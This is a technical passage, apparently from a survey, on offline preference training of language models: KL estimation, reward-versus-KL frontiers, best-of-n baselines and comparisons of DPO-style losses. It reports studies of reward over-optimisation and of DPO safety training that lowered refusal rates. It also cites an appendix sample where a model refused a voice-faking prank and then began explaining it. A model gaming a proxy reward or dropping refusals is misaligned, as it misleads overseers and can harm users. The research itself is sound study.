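The Rao–Blackwellised estimate roughly halves the variance, about as much as sampling twice as many responses would. Schulman's estimate was far noisier than the plain one, and numerical errors made it too low. Reducing the weight on its added terms fixed both problems but gave no improvement over the plain estimate. The test used one small model and short texts, so the reduction in variance may differ for long answers. With several hundred prompts, the plain estimate is usually good enough.

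The formula that measures KL best may still be a poor training penalty. If code uses the plain log-ratio as a loss on sampled responses, its gradient averages zero. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that this loss is equivalent to having no KL penalty, and that Schulman's formula gives a biased gradient. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), half the squared log-ratio gives the right gradient but the wrong value. For a response with a log-ratio of 30 nats, for example, it gives 450. "KL" figures from two training logs may therefore not be comparable if the logs use different formulas.

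### Nats per token and nats per response

A divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 300-token response. The reward-and-KL objective subtracts β times this total, so the frontier should plot reward against the total.

Per-token figures are useful for comparing tasks with different response lengths, but they don't show the extra divergence that comes from longer responses. If two policies both diverge by 0.1 nats per token, but one writes 150 tokens and the other writes 300, their total KL divergences are 15 and 30 nats. This matters particularly for DPO, which Park and colleagues found could double the length of answers.

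There are also two ways to average over tokens. Suppose one response has 50 tokens and a log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 350 tokens and a log-ratio of 35 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.11 nats per token. Averaging the per-token rates of the two responses, 0.2 and 0.1, gives 0.15. Reporting the average response length and the KL per response avoids the ambiguity.

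### Checkpoints or a sweep over β

Saving checkpoints from a single training run takes the least compute of any way to draw a curve of reward against KL divergence. The curve shows how the policy moved away from the reference model during training, which depends on the learning rate and the order of the data as well as on the objective. Its intermediate points are not the optimal policies for any particular β.

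Training to the end at each β comes closer to the definition of the frontier but requires a separate run for each point. It also does not guarantee evenly spaced KL values. KL can rise and then fall as β increases, as it did in Kruzhilov's experiments, so the horizontal axis should show measured KL rather than β.

Tang and colleagues varied both β and training length, evaluating a checkpoint every 2,000 steps over 20,000 steps for each β. With the DPO loss, the points from neighbouring values of β formed one curve. Stopping a low-β run early gave about the same KL and win rate as training for longer at a higher β. However, no single run covered the whole curve. At β = 0.01 the policy soon moved into the region where quality falls, and at β = 100 it stayed so close to the starting policy that it had trouble reaching the best win rate.

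Picking the best points from many noisy measurements also makes a frontier look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 measurements will exceed the true value by about 0.19 on average, compared with about 0.12 for the highest of five. A method with more runs or checkpoints therefore has an unfair advantage. Measuring the selected policies again on new prompts can remove it.

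### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

A simple alternative to training is to sample n responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. This also defines a policy, so it has a reward and a KL divergence. For many years, papers used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound, and that the best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the reference model with probability at most n/(n + 1). The intuition is that the fresh response has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of all n + 1 responses.

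| n | Highest possible KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rates apply when the reward model that selects the response also judges it. They can be much lower with a different judge.

In the running example, best-of-2 picks C unless both samples are A or B, so C's probability is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The policy's expected reward is 1.11 at a KL of 0.14 nats, where the frontier is at 1.13. Best-of-4 reaches 1.53 at 0.56 nats, where the frontier is at 1.55. Best-of-n is therefore a strong baseline here, even though it involves no training.

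The formula for KL is accurate when the n samples are almost certain to differ. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ = one in a million. It fails when only a few responses are plausible. With two equally likely responses, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues saw large errors with Gemma 9B on questions such as the capital of France. They propose an estimator that accounts for the selected response's probability under the reference model.

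The formula can only overstate the KL, so it places best-of-n too far to the right on a plot of reward against KL. A trained policy that appears to beat best-of-n by a small amount may therefore not beat it.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that, among methods that sample from the reference model and score the results with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate but not for expected reward. For a fair comparison with a trained policy, best-of-n should select responses using only a reward model that was available for training, and an independent reward model should score the results.

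Best-of-n sampling covers only the low end of the KL axis, because reaching 30 nats would require an n of about 30 trillion. It is still a useful comparison for policies at higher KL. If a policy at 30 nats scores no higher than best-of-16 does at 1.84 nats, most of its divergence has produced no measurable gain in reward. The policy may have changed its wording, format or length in ways that do not raise the reward model's score.

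### Why an offline loss does not control the KL

Offline losses penalise log-ratios on stored answers. Tang and colleagues showed that such a penalty has the same gradient as the KL divergence only when the answers come from the current policy. Even if the reference model generated all the stored answers, the gradients match only at the start of training.

Suppose the running example's dataset contains B and C but never A. A policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for A, B and C makes B and C each one fifth as likely as they are under the reference policy. Their log-ratios are equal, so the margin is zero, and so is a penalty on the squared margin. But the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, and the expected reward has fallen from 0.70 to 0.14.

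Tang and colleagues give another example, in which the reference model is a mixture of three bell curves and the policy is the same mixture shifted sideways. The KL is lowest when the shift is zero. When the penalty is computed on data from a different mixture, it has several minima, some at shifts far from zero, so gradient descent on the penalty could stop at a policy with a large KL. In their summarisation runs, the KL varied slightly more under DPO's logistic loss than under most of the other losses.

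Averaging the log-ratio over the stored answers does not give the KL either. If the reference model wrote them, this average equals minus the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In the running example at β = 1, the average is −0.33, while the true KL is 0.32. In theory, one can correct the average by weighting each answer by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. But an answer that is 10 nats more probable under the policy gets a weight of about 22,000, so a few answers would determine the result.

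Measuring KL therefore requires sampling, even if the training does not. Sampling one response to each of 512 prompts, from five checkpoints for each of four values of β, gives 10,240 responses. This is far fewer than the two million that Ziegler and colleagues sampled in each of their main online runs.

### The first curves

Rafailov and colleagues made an early plot of reward against KL for offline training. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They compared several methods, including DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online reinforcement learning method. They did 22 runs across all methods, with different settings, and measured reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

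PPO and DPO have the same optimum, so the gap between them reflects how closely each run approached it. The classifier also labelled the winners in DPO's training pairs, so the plot doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong. For summaries and dialogue, where no true reward was available, Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates instead.

Also in 2023, Xiong and colleagues plotted similar curves for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on helpfulness dialogues. In place of a human labeller, they used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to choose the preferred response in each training pair and later to supply the gold reward. They kept β at 0.1 and tested the policies on 5,000 prompts from the same source as the training dialogues and 5,000 from UltraFeedback.

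Besides DPO, the comparison included rejection sampling optimisation (RSO). RSO trains its own reward model on the labels and uses it to filter new responses, so that those it keeps resemble samples from the optimal policy. It then runs DPO on pairs of these responses. Few responses pass the filter when β is small. If the average response scores 1 point below the best, the acceptance rate at β = 0.1 is about 0.00004. Xiong and colleagues therefore devised a multi-step version that approaches the target policy in stages and accepts more than a third of the responses at each stage. A fourth method, hybrid DPO, replaced part of the original data with newly labelled responses, keeping the total number of labels the same.

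| Method | Gold reward, same source | Gold reward, UltraFeedback | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Hybrid DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The table gives only the best policy for each method, so it does not show how the methods compare at the same KL. The curves show that multi-step RSO achieved a higher reward than ordinary RSO at every KL. Its answers were also shorter, so length does not explain the gain. For hybrid DPO, the curve improved with each of the three rounds, but average length also grew from 161 to 263, which may account for part of the improvement.

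Xiong and colleagues also found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually did not have the highest gold reward. Gold reward could peak after two or three epochs. They chose the DPO checkpoint by gold reward, which gave this baseline some help it would not have in a real project. Gorbatovski and colleagues have since plotted quality against KL for a wider range of objectives.

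### DPO, DRO, CoPG and ShiQ on a 7B model

Clavier and colleagues made the most direct comparison of DPO and DRO with the objectives for scored answers. They trained Cohere's R7B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues for one epoch. Every 50 steps, the policy answered the same batch of 128 validation prompts, and a reward model trained only on the training split scored the answers. For each method, they tried β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the best. The learning rate was always 1e-6.

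ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards with similar KL divergences, while DPO and DRO covered a narrower range of rewards. This narrower range does not by itself mean that DPO and DRO had a worse frontier, because a policy that stays closer to the reference model also tends to get a lower reward. Clavier and colleagues describe the KL as similar only for ShiQ and CoPG.

A second experiment, on UltraFeedback, gives clearer evidence about DPO, which reached about the same reward as ShiQ and CoPG but at a much higher KL divergence. The search over β was uneven, because Clavier and colleagues tried eleven values for ShiQ before narrowing the range to five, but tried only five for CoPG and DPO. They report that the learning rate made little difference.

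Neither experiment tested DRO-V, the method that Richemond and colleagues recommend. The first used the formula behind DRO-P, the weaker variant without a value network, and the UltraFeedback experiment did not include either variant.

With 128 prompts, only large differences are reliable. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across responses, each average has a standard error of 0.09. The difference between two methods then has to be about 0.25 to be distinguishable from noise, or somewhat less if both tend to score low on the same prompts. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the curves look smoother than this suggests, because an unusual batch shifts a whole curve up or down. The KL estimates are uncertain too. In Amini and colleagues' test, a quarter as many prompts would have doubled the plain estimate's standard deviation to about 0.32 nats, and the KL probably varies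 more across R7B's longer answers.

The reward model is also not fully independent, because it was trained on the same dataset as the policies, though not on the validation prompts. It may therefore share biases with the training signal. ShiQ, CoPG and DRO train on numerical rewards, whereas DPO uses only which answer was preferred, so some of DPO's disadvantage may come from having less information.

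In the sample outputs in Clavier and colleagues' appendix, models that refused a request to fake someone's voice for a cruel prank often went on to write the user's next message and their own reply. In one output from step 600, the DRO model refused, exchanged goodbyes with the imaginary user, and then began explaining how to fake a voice when that user asked again. This invented dialogue is a further problem because it can add to the KL per response, and the amount may differ between methods. Reporting response lengths, or cutting each answer where the model starts to write for the user, would have made the KL figures easier to interpret.

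The two experiments support the claim that ShiQ and CoPG perform about equally well on single-turn tasks. They also give moderate evidence that, when numerical rewards are available, both methods achieve more reward than DPO for the same KL divergence, although both come from Cohere and the tests used only one of its models. The experiments don't establish how DRO compares with these methods. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* noted in 2025 that DRO had no open implementation, which made it harder to test.

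## How offline training goes wrong and how to tell

A plot of reward against KL can show that a policy has got worse, but not why. The cause matters because stopping earlier, filtering the data and changing the loss each help with different problems. Most of these problems don't show up in DPO's loss or accuracy, so finding them requires examining newly generated answers.

### Over-optimisation

When training pursues an imperfect measure of quality, true quality tends to rise at first and then fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for methods with an explicit reward model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and judged 100,000 comparisons. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then used each proxy either for reinforcement learning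 or to pick the best of n sampled answers. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold reward to zero. The gold reward then followed

d · (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

d · (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

where a and b are fitted constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The first curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, gold reward peaks at 1.79 when KL is 20 nats, falls to 1.1 at 80 nats and is back to zero at 148. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL. It only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

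DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its outputs still rises and then falls, as it does with methods that have one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased.

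The decline often began early. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the loosely constrained runs did best after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as KL kept growing. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates (92,000 comparisons at a batch size of 128), and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost at once. IPO kept KL lower than the other losses did at the same β, and at the largest model size it showed little or no decline.

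The metrics usually logged during training did not show when the win rate peaked. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs had little relation to the win rate. IPO's accuracy seemed weakly related to it, but the relation disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about as well as theirs. Each setting had a single run, and with 256 test prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small dip in one curve could be noise. The stronger evidence for the rise and fall is that the same pattern recurs across losses and model sizes, and for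 DPO and SLiC also with Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data.

The simplest remedies are to keep an earlier checkpoint or raise β. Adjusting β for each pair, as Lee and colleagues do, gave a higher peak than DPO in one small comparison. Correcting for length changed the curve of win rate against KL in the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, but it did not remove the decline and may have worsened it.

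More data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with a KL of at most K, chosen using M comparisons, can gain at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more KL cannot raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most log 2, or 0.7 nats, to the useful KL budget.

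In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Peak gold reward therefore grows much more slowly than a power of M, though only the results for the larger proxies distinguished √log M from log M. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so log M is not a suitable KL limit for a DPO run.

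### Preferred answers that lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the margin, which can grow while both answers become less likely. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, No is labelled better than Never, and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference model | After training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| Never | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.79 | 2.07 |

The margin is 2.30, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10, and the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

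Razin, Malladi and colleagues produced this effect in real models (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the probability of the preferred answer before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Probability of the preferred answer | Some of the answers that gained |
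|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the new answers mean the same as the old one. In the other rows, the preferred and rejected answers are similar, and probability shifted to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

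Razin and colleagues trace this to the model's last layer. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, and a token's logit is the dot product of h with a vector stored for that token. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Here is an example with invented vectors, in which the first coordinate stands for agreement:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit after a step of (1, 1) |
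|---|---|---|
| No | (−3, 1) | −2 |
| Never | (−4, 0) | −4 |
| Yes | (3, 1) | +4 |

The step is the vector for No minus the vector for Never. It raises No by 2 relative to Never, as the loss requires. But the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two words share, and the resulting vector points towards Yes.

For longer answers, let H_w be the sum of the vectors h at every position in the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues' similarity score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

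H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

and computing it takes one pass over the dataset without any training. To test it, they trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more its preferred answers fell in probability, and in the lowest-scoring sets they rose. Counting the edits that separate the two texts did not predict the effect.

In the most serious case, safety training with DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each unsafe prompt and used a classifier to mark refusals as better. The model already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models showed similar drops on held-out prompts.

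Adding a supervised term on the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates by more, but this filter discards most of the data, and refusal rates fell again when it kept more than about 15% of the pairs. For a narrow goal such as refusal, a simpler option is to drop pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply, since these tended to have the highest scores. The supervised term is easier to use on a broad dataset. The same likelihood term also kept one of Leng and colleagues' objectives from collapsing in 2026.

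A fall in the probability of preferred answers can be harmless. If SFT used those answers, they resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average log-ratio starts near zero and has to fall as the policy moves. In the Pythia runs of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first as this average fell, and declined only later. Razin and colleagues also expect the effect to be harmless in much general instruction training. TRL logs the average implicit reward of preferred answers as "rewards/chosen". A steep fall in this metric doesn't prove damage, but it is a reason to read the model's outputs.

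### Answers that the data rarely cover

Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL penalty only at the optimum, so the penalty isn't guaranteed to hold at earlier checkpoints. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak even at the optimum. The data show how good an answer is only if they contain similar answers, and the KL penalty is small for moving to answers that almost never appear in the data. A policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from that model.

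They propose adding a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which depends on the average probability ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's answers. In the same example, this average is 10,000. It matters because it limits how far errors in the learned reward can grow. If e is the error on an answer, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π |e| ≤ √( E_π[u] · E_ref[e²] )

The average error on the policy's answers is therefore at most 100 times the typical error on the reference model's answers, and no smaller factor holds for every possible error.

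Wang and colleagues' method for replacing the KL divergence does not work with χ² alone, so Huang and colleagues keep the KL term as well. The resulting method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss:

L_χPO = −log σ( β · φ(u_w) − β · φ(u_l) ), where φ(u) = u + log u

The full version also clips the difference inside σ to between minus and plus twice the highest possible reward. With log-ratios of +2 and −3 and β = 0.1, the difference is 1.23, compared with 0.5 under DPO, so the loss reaches a given level with a smaller rise in the preferred answer's probability. If both answers have become very rare, u is close to zero and the gradient is almost the same as DPO's. The new term therefore does not directly raise the probability of a preferred answer that has already collapsed.

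Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example that has four answers. The numbers below are for n = 10 and β = 0.1. The data happen to contain neither of the two rare answers, and the fitted reward confuses them.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
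| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The expected true reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. Some of the gap between DPO and χPO comes from using the same β for both. DPO's best result is 0.34, at a β of about 0.55, while χPO's is 0.37, at about 0.15. The difference grows as n increases and the two rare answers become rarer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a more elaborate version of the example, DPO does poorly at every value of β.

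Their general guarantee compares χPO with any other policy π_c. Given n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of π_c's by no more than a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √( κ · log(N/δ) / n )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here R is the highest possible reward, N is the number of policies that the model can represent, and V limits how much two implicit rewards can differ. The coverage number κ is the average of π_c/π_ref over π_c's answers. In the running example with answers A, B and C, it is 5 for a policy that always gives answer C. The comparable guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if the policy of interest is well covered.

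The theorem assumes that the reference model generated the stored answers, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the model can represent the optimal policy exactly. The best β depends on κ and on true rewards, which nobody knows in advance. The formula shows how errors shrink with more data, but it doesn't give a usable error bar because the factor exp(2R) is about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO with a supervised term lacks this guarantee for realistic models. This is consistent with the refusal experiments, where the term only had to stop a common kind of answer from becoming less common.

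The practical evidence for χPO is much narrower than the theory. The χPO paper's experiments compare it with DPO on the Reddit summaries. A fair comparison requires tuning β separately for each loss, as the four answers show. χPO is worth trying when a dataset covers few kinds of answer and a low β gives poor results.

### When no policy fits the preferences

DPO recovers the KL-regularised optimum only if the network can represent a policy with the right margin for every pair. The network uses the same weights for all prompts and answers, so correcting one margin can disturb another. If no policy the network can represent fits every margin, DPO selects the policy whose predicted choices are closest to the labellers' on average across the dataset, so the result depends on how often each kind of pair appears.

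The running example shows how much this can matter. Answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. Suppose the network has a single adjustable number θ, and it multiplies the three reference probabilities by exp(θ), 1 and exp(3θ) before rescaling them to sum to one. Raising C's probability relative to B then always raises A's relative to B as well. With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO gives these policies:

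| Pairs in the data | A | B | C | Expected reward | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| B and C only | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| A and C only | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| All three, equally often | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In the first row, every comparison is sound and the policy predicts the labellers' choices perfectly, yet its expected reward is below the reference model's 0.70. Training on the preference for B over A lowered θ, which also lowered C's probability. Fitting an accurate reward model and then directly optimising reward minus KL would reach 0.89 with the same limited network, by giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.11 and 0.54. DPO and this two-stage method are therefore not always equivalent, even with perfect labels.

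A real model is far more flexible than this one, and it is hard to tell how much misspecification contributes to a disappointing run. The smallest Pythia model's early decline is consistent with misspecification, but also with other effects of size. Training again with a different mix of pair types tests for it more directly. If a policy could fit every preference, unlimited data would lead to the same policy under any mix that still connected all the answers. A change larger than the difference between repeated runs therefore suggests limited capacity or patchy data, and repeating the test with a larger model helps to separate the two. The remedies for limited capacity are to use a larger model or to train all the weights instead of a small added set, while the remedy for patchy data is to collect pairs that compare the answers the policy has to choose between.

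### Penalising changes inside the model

All the penalties so far compare the probabilities of texts. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' internal representations instead, because two sentences can share most of their tokens and mean different things. "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" as text, but closer to "Good morning to you" in meaning.

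GANPO passes each stored answer through the policy and the reference model and takes the final-layer vectors from both. A discriminator network learns to identify which model the vectors came from. The policy trains on its usual preference loss plus a term that makes the vectors harder for the discriminator to classify, which pulls the two sets together. Preferred and rejected answers have separate discriminators. The method also works with SimPO, but it adds back the reference model that SimPO normally does without.

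These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B with GANPO | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8% | 29.7% | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| SimPO | 36.0% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

The gains of 0.7 to 2.2 points came without longer answers, but differences of this size could partly be noise on a benchmark with 805 prompts. The results also depend on the discriminator's design, as the Gemma model scored slightly below plain DPO when the discriminator was a simple network instead of a transformer.

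Sampling at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely tokens more common, gives stronger evidence. On IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit formatting instructions, the DPO model's accuracy dropped by nearly 20% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, while GANPO's dropped less. This suggests that DPO had damaged the model's token probabilities in ways that don't show at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token.

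GANPO still computes its penalty on stored answers, so it doesn't directly constrain what the policy generates outside them. Jiang and colleagues also didn't plot quality against KL, which would show whether the method delays over-optimisation or just improves an ordinary run. As of early 2026, GANPO is a promising addition for models that must work at high temperatures, but it requires training and tuning two more networks.

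### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate falls while KL grows and the loss keeps improving | Over-optimisation | Evaluate earlier checkpoints and a higher β with an independent judge |
| "rewards/chosen" falls steeply while "rewards/margins" grows | Probability is moving to answers outside the data | Read new answers to training prompts, measure key behaviours such as refusal, and rank pairs by CHES score |
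| A kind of answer that is rare in the data becomes common | The KL penalty is too weak for poorly covered answers | Look for new answers with very high log-ratios, and count similar ones in the data |
| Results change with the mix of pairs by more than they do between repeated runs | The model cannot fit all the preferences, or the data leave gaps | Repeat the comparison with a larger model and with pairs that fill the gaps |
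| Answers get longer as the win rate rises | Length bias | Compare answers of similar length |
| Quality is good at temperature 0 but poor at 1 | Training has damaged the probabilities of less likely tokens | Test the reference model and the policy at several temperatures |
| Margins keep growing on pairs that are already ranked correctly | Unanimous labels, for which DPO has no finite target | Compare with IPO, or stop earlier |

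## What controlled comparisons of the objectives found

Papers that introduce a new objective usually report that it beats DPO by a few points on a chat benchmark. Such a lead can appear even when the two objectives are equally good, because researchers may tune their own method more thoroughly than the baselines or copy the baselines' scores from earlier papers.

The starting model and data can matter more than the loss. When Meng and colleagues applied DPO to a Llama 3 8B model they had fine-tuned themselves, the resulting model won 18.2% of comparisons on one benchmark. When they applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct, with pairs sampled from that model, the resulting model won 40.3%. The random seed matters too, and most papers train each method only once. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports scores of 16.5% and 12.4% on the same mathematics test for a 3-billion-parameter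 model trained by DPO with two different seeds. Chat benchmarks usually use a language model as the judge, and such judges tend to favour long answers.

### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts from five datasets. The model being tested answers each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo compares that answer with its own. A model can raise its win rate by writing more, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. The benchmark, as described in *RainbowPO*, fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Averaging the predictions with the length difference set to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if the regression predicts a 50% chance of winning and the answer's extra length contributes 0.4 to the log-odds, removing that contribution lowers the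 chance to 40%.

The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction does not entirely remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model trained to follow length requests varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the length requested.

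Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, which an automatic pipeline selected from crowdsourced data. GPT-4 Turbo again acts as the judge, but it compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at a cost of $20 per evaluation. In Meng and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% against 21.0%) but much lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% against 32.1%). This may be because CPO writes longer answers and Arena-Hard's original scoring has no length penalty.

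A benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena shows that it can rank a wide range of models, but versions of one model trained with different losses have much closer scores. For 8-billion-parameter models, Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and confidence intervals of nearly 2 points either side on Arena-Hard. Neither benchmark can therefore reliably separate two methods that differ by one point.

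### SimPO's lead in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other offline methods in four settings. They report tuning every baseline thoroughly. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard.

In 2026, Gorbatovski and colleagues used nearly the same recipe, with supervised fine-tuning on the UltraChat dataset and then preference training on UltraFeedback. The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

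| Method | Llama 3 8B, published in 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 27.7% |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 3.8 points to 0.8, and IPO and ORPO moved ahead of it. The two base models differ, so tuning does not account for the whole rise. The comparison is closer on Mistral 7B, where IPO's score rose from 11.8% to 24.5% and SimPO's from 21.5% to 23.1%, although the 2026 runs started from a slightly weaker fine-tuned model. Most of SimPO's earlier lead over IPO on this measure was therefore probably due to weak settings for IPO.

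SimPO kept an advantage on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B it scored 22.3%, compared with 15.9% for IPO, and with Llama 3.1 8B 21.5%, compared with 19.0% for DPO. Longer answers could partly explain these leads.

### Eight losses after the same fine-tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). For each base model, they trained with all eight losses from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, using the same preference pairs for one epoch. They dropped the supervised term from ORPO and ASFT and added a coefficient β to both. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

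These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B. The second column of scores averages the best three settings of each method, to guard against one lucky run.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average of best three settings | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% |
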